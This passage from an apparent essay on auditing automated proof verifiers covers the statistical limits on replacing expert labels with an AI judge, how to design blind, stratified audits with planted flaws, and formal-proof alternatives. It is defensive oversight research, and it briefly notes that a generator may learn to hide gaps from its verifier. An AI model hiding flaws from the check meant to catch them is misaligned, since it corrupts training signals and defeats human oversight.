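| Measurement | If the cycle has stalled | If it is still improving |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that contradict a single reading by the previous verifier | Almost none | A steady supply |
| Flawed proofs that the new verifier catches and the old one missed | Almost none | Many, by experts' judgement |
| Experts' grades for the generator's proofs on new problems | Flat | Rising |

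The share of discarded proofs would also be useful. If it is large, the cycle still has difficult proofs but may no longer be able to learn from them. DeepSeek published none of these figures. Its contest results come only from the final model, so they can't show whether the last two iterations improved it.

A stalled cycle isn't dangerous if its labels are right, but it weakens the case for removing experts because the cycle might need their labels on the discarded proofs to start improving again.

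### How many expert labels a judge can save

Another option is to keep a small number of expert labels and use them to correct a large number of automated ones. Dorner and colleagues studied how much expert work this could save when the aim is to measure a model's true score. One simple method is

corrected score = automated score on many cases + average of (expert score − automated score) on a few cases

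If the automated labeller accepts 96% of 10,000 proofs, and on a small audited sample it accepts six percentage points more than the experts do, the corrected estimate is 90%. This correction removes the labeller's bias on average, but it is only as precise as the audited sample allows.

Even with unlimited automated verdicts and the best possible unbiased method, each expert label is worth at most

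1 / (1 − ρ²)

expert labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the automated ones. Three invented labellers with about the same agreement give very different results:

| Labeller | Agreement | Most that one expert label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 97% of proofs at random, when 97% are valid | 94% | 1.0 |
| Accepts every valid proof and catches 40% of flawed ones, when 90% are valid | 94% | 1.6 |
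| Is right about 94% of valid and 94% of flawed proofs, when half are valid | 94% | 4.4 |

The random labeller doesn't help. With the second labeller, from the 200-proof example, 125 expert labels could at best be as useful as 200 without it.

The main theorem covers judges that are no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, meaning that their agreement with experts is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true score. For these judges, ρ² can't exceed one half, so automated verdicts can't save more than half of the expert labels. The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes, for example, might save up to 90% of the labels.

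Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons between chatbots' answers. One expert label combined with a model's judgments was almost always worth less than two expert labels alone, and often much less. The exceptions came when a leading model judged a far weaker one, or when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

These results concern measuring a model's score, so they don't prove that automated labels are useless for training. They also don't rule out DeepSeek's approach, because the theorem doesn't apply when checking is much easier than solving. But a developer can't justify dropping the experts by assuming that checking is much easier, since measuring the difference requires expert labels. At the frontier, where the verifier may be no better than the generator, it is safer to expect that automated verdicts will reduce the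 number of expert labels an audit needs by half at most.

### An audit that could support the claim

An adequate audit has to measure how often the verifier misses faults in proofs that the current generator writes, which requires several precautions.

The experts should first read the proofs without seeing the automated labels or analyses. Accepted, rejected and discarded proofs should arrive in random order, so the experts can't guess the label from the batch. After recording their verdicts, they can read the machine's criticisms and revise their judgements. Both sets of verdicts should be kept, to show how many faults the experts missed on their own and how many the verifier missed.

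The developers should draw a new sample in every iteration and keep it out of the verifier's training until they have measured the results. Otherwise, the verifier could learn the right labels for those proofs and do better on the audit than on other proofs. They should also decide in advance what error rate would make them bring back human labels.

A simple random sample would waste effort on clear rejections. Wrong acceptances are the larger danger, because they reward flawed proofs and teach the next verifier to accept them. An audit should therefore include extra accepted proofs, as well as enough discarded ones to show what the labelling rule leaves out. In an invented example, experts check 600 of 10,000 proofs:

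| Automated result | All proofs | Checked | Flawed among those checked | Estimated flawed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,000 | 400 | 40 | 600 |
| Rejected | 3,000 | 100 | 95 | 2,850 |
| Discarded | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 500 |

Among the labelled proofs, the rule caught an estimated 2,850 of 3,450 flawed ones, a true-negative rate of 83%. The raw counts give 95 out of 135, or 70%, because the sample deliberately over-represents accepted proofs, so the developers have to scale each group back to its real size before combining them.

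The rates can also differ between easy and hard problems, or between algebra and geometry. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates when estimating a model's score, and allows these rates to vary between groups of cases. An audit should report the rates for each group, since a good overall rate could hide a field in which the verifier misses most faults.

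The developers should plant flaws in some of the proofs. Suppose they remove a necessary step from 50 valid proofs and mix these in with the others. If the experts catch 45 of the planted flaws and the verifier catches 30, the experts' true-negative rate on them is 90% and the verifier's is 60%. The developers can then correct for the experts' mistakes. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated number of flawed proofs among those accepted in the table would rise from 600 to about 670.

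That assumption will often be too optimistic, because a step that a person has deleted may be easier to notice than a gap that the generator has learned to hide. Better test cases would imitate faults that earlier verifiers missed. Planted flaws can't reveal a kind of error that nobody has thought of, so they can only supplement the blind reading.

Such an audit is practical for contest mathematics. A team like the 13 judges who worked with Dekoninck and colleagues, reading at the same pace, could get through 600 proofs in three or four days, or in about a week if two people read each one. DeepSeek would have needed far fewer experts for the audit than for labelling every new proof by hand.

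### Where experts can't judge

An audit is impossible if no expert can reliably tell whether a proof is correct. Some alternatives avoid this problem, and others only reduce it.

The most secure option is to require a formal proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires systems to prove or disprove conjectures in Lean. Its 68 problems were open in August 2026, so there were no known solutions to compare with the systems' answers. Experts still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but they don't have to follow a proof that may be beyond them. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, so a training cycle that accepted only formal proofs would have very few successes to learn from on problems this hard.

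For proofs in ordinary language, experts may be able to judge a specific criticism even when checking the whole argument would take too long. *One-Sided Verification* reports using its system on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. The system found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions held after corrections. Having experts check specific criticisms is a good use of their limited time, but a proof may be invalid even if the system finds no mistakes in it.

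Developers can also simulate this situation with problems that experts understand. *One-Sided Verification* deliberately used fairly weak models to verify solutions to problems that those models couldn't reliably solve, then compared the verdicts with known labels. This gives some idea of what happens when a verifier judges work beyond its ability. Applying the results to strong models is still an extrapolation, because their errors on unsolved problems may be of a different kind.

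A panel of other models is the weakest substitute for experts. Kohli found that all nine judges gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, even though they came from seven model families. Developers can use disagreement within such a panel to decide which proofs experts should read first, but they shouldn't treat agreement as an expert's approval.

When none of these methods settles the matter, developers can still use the automated labels in training, as long as they keep testing the model on problems where someone can check the results. They should describe each proof by the checks it has passed. *From Solvers to Research* argues, in discussing AI's work on the Erdős problems, that model screening, expert review and checking by a proof assistant support different claims. However consistent the readings are, a proof that has passed only 64 readings by the model that generated it is a candidate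 for review.
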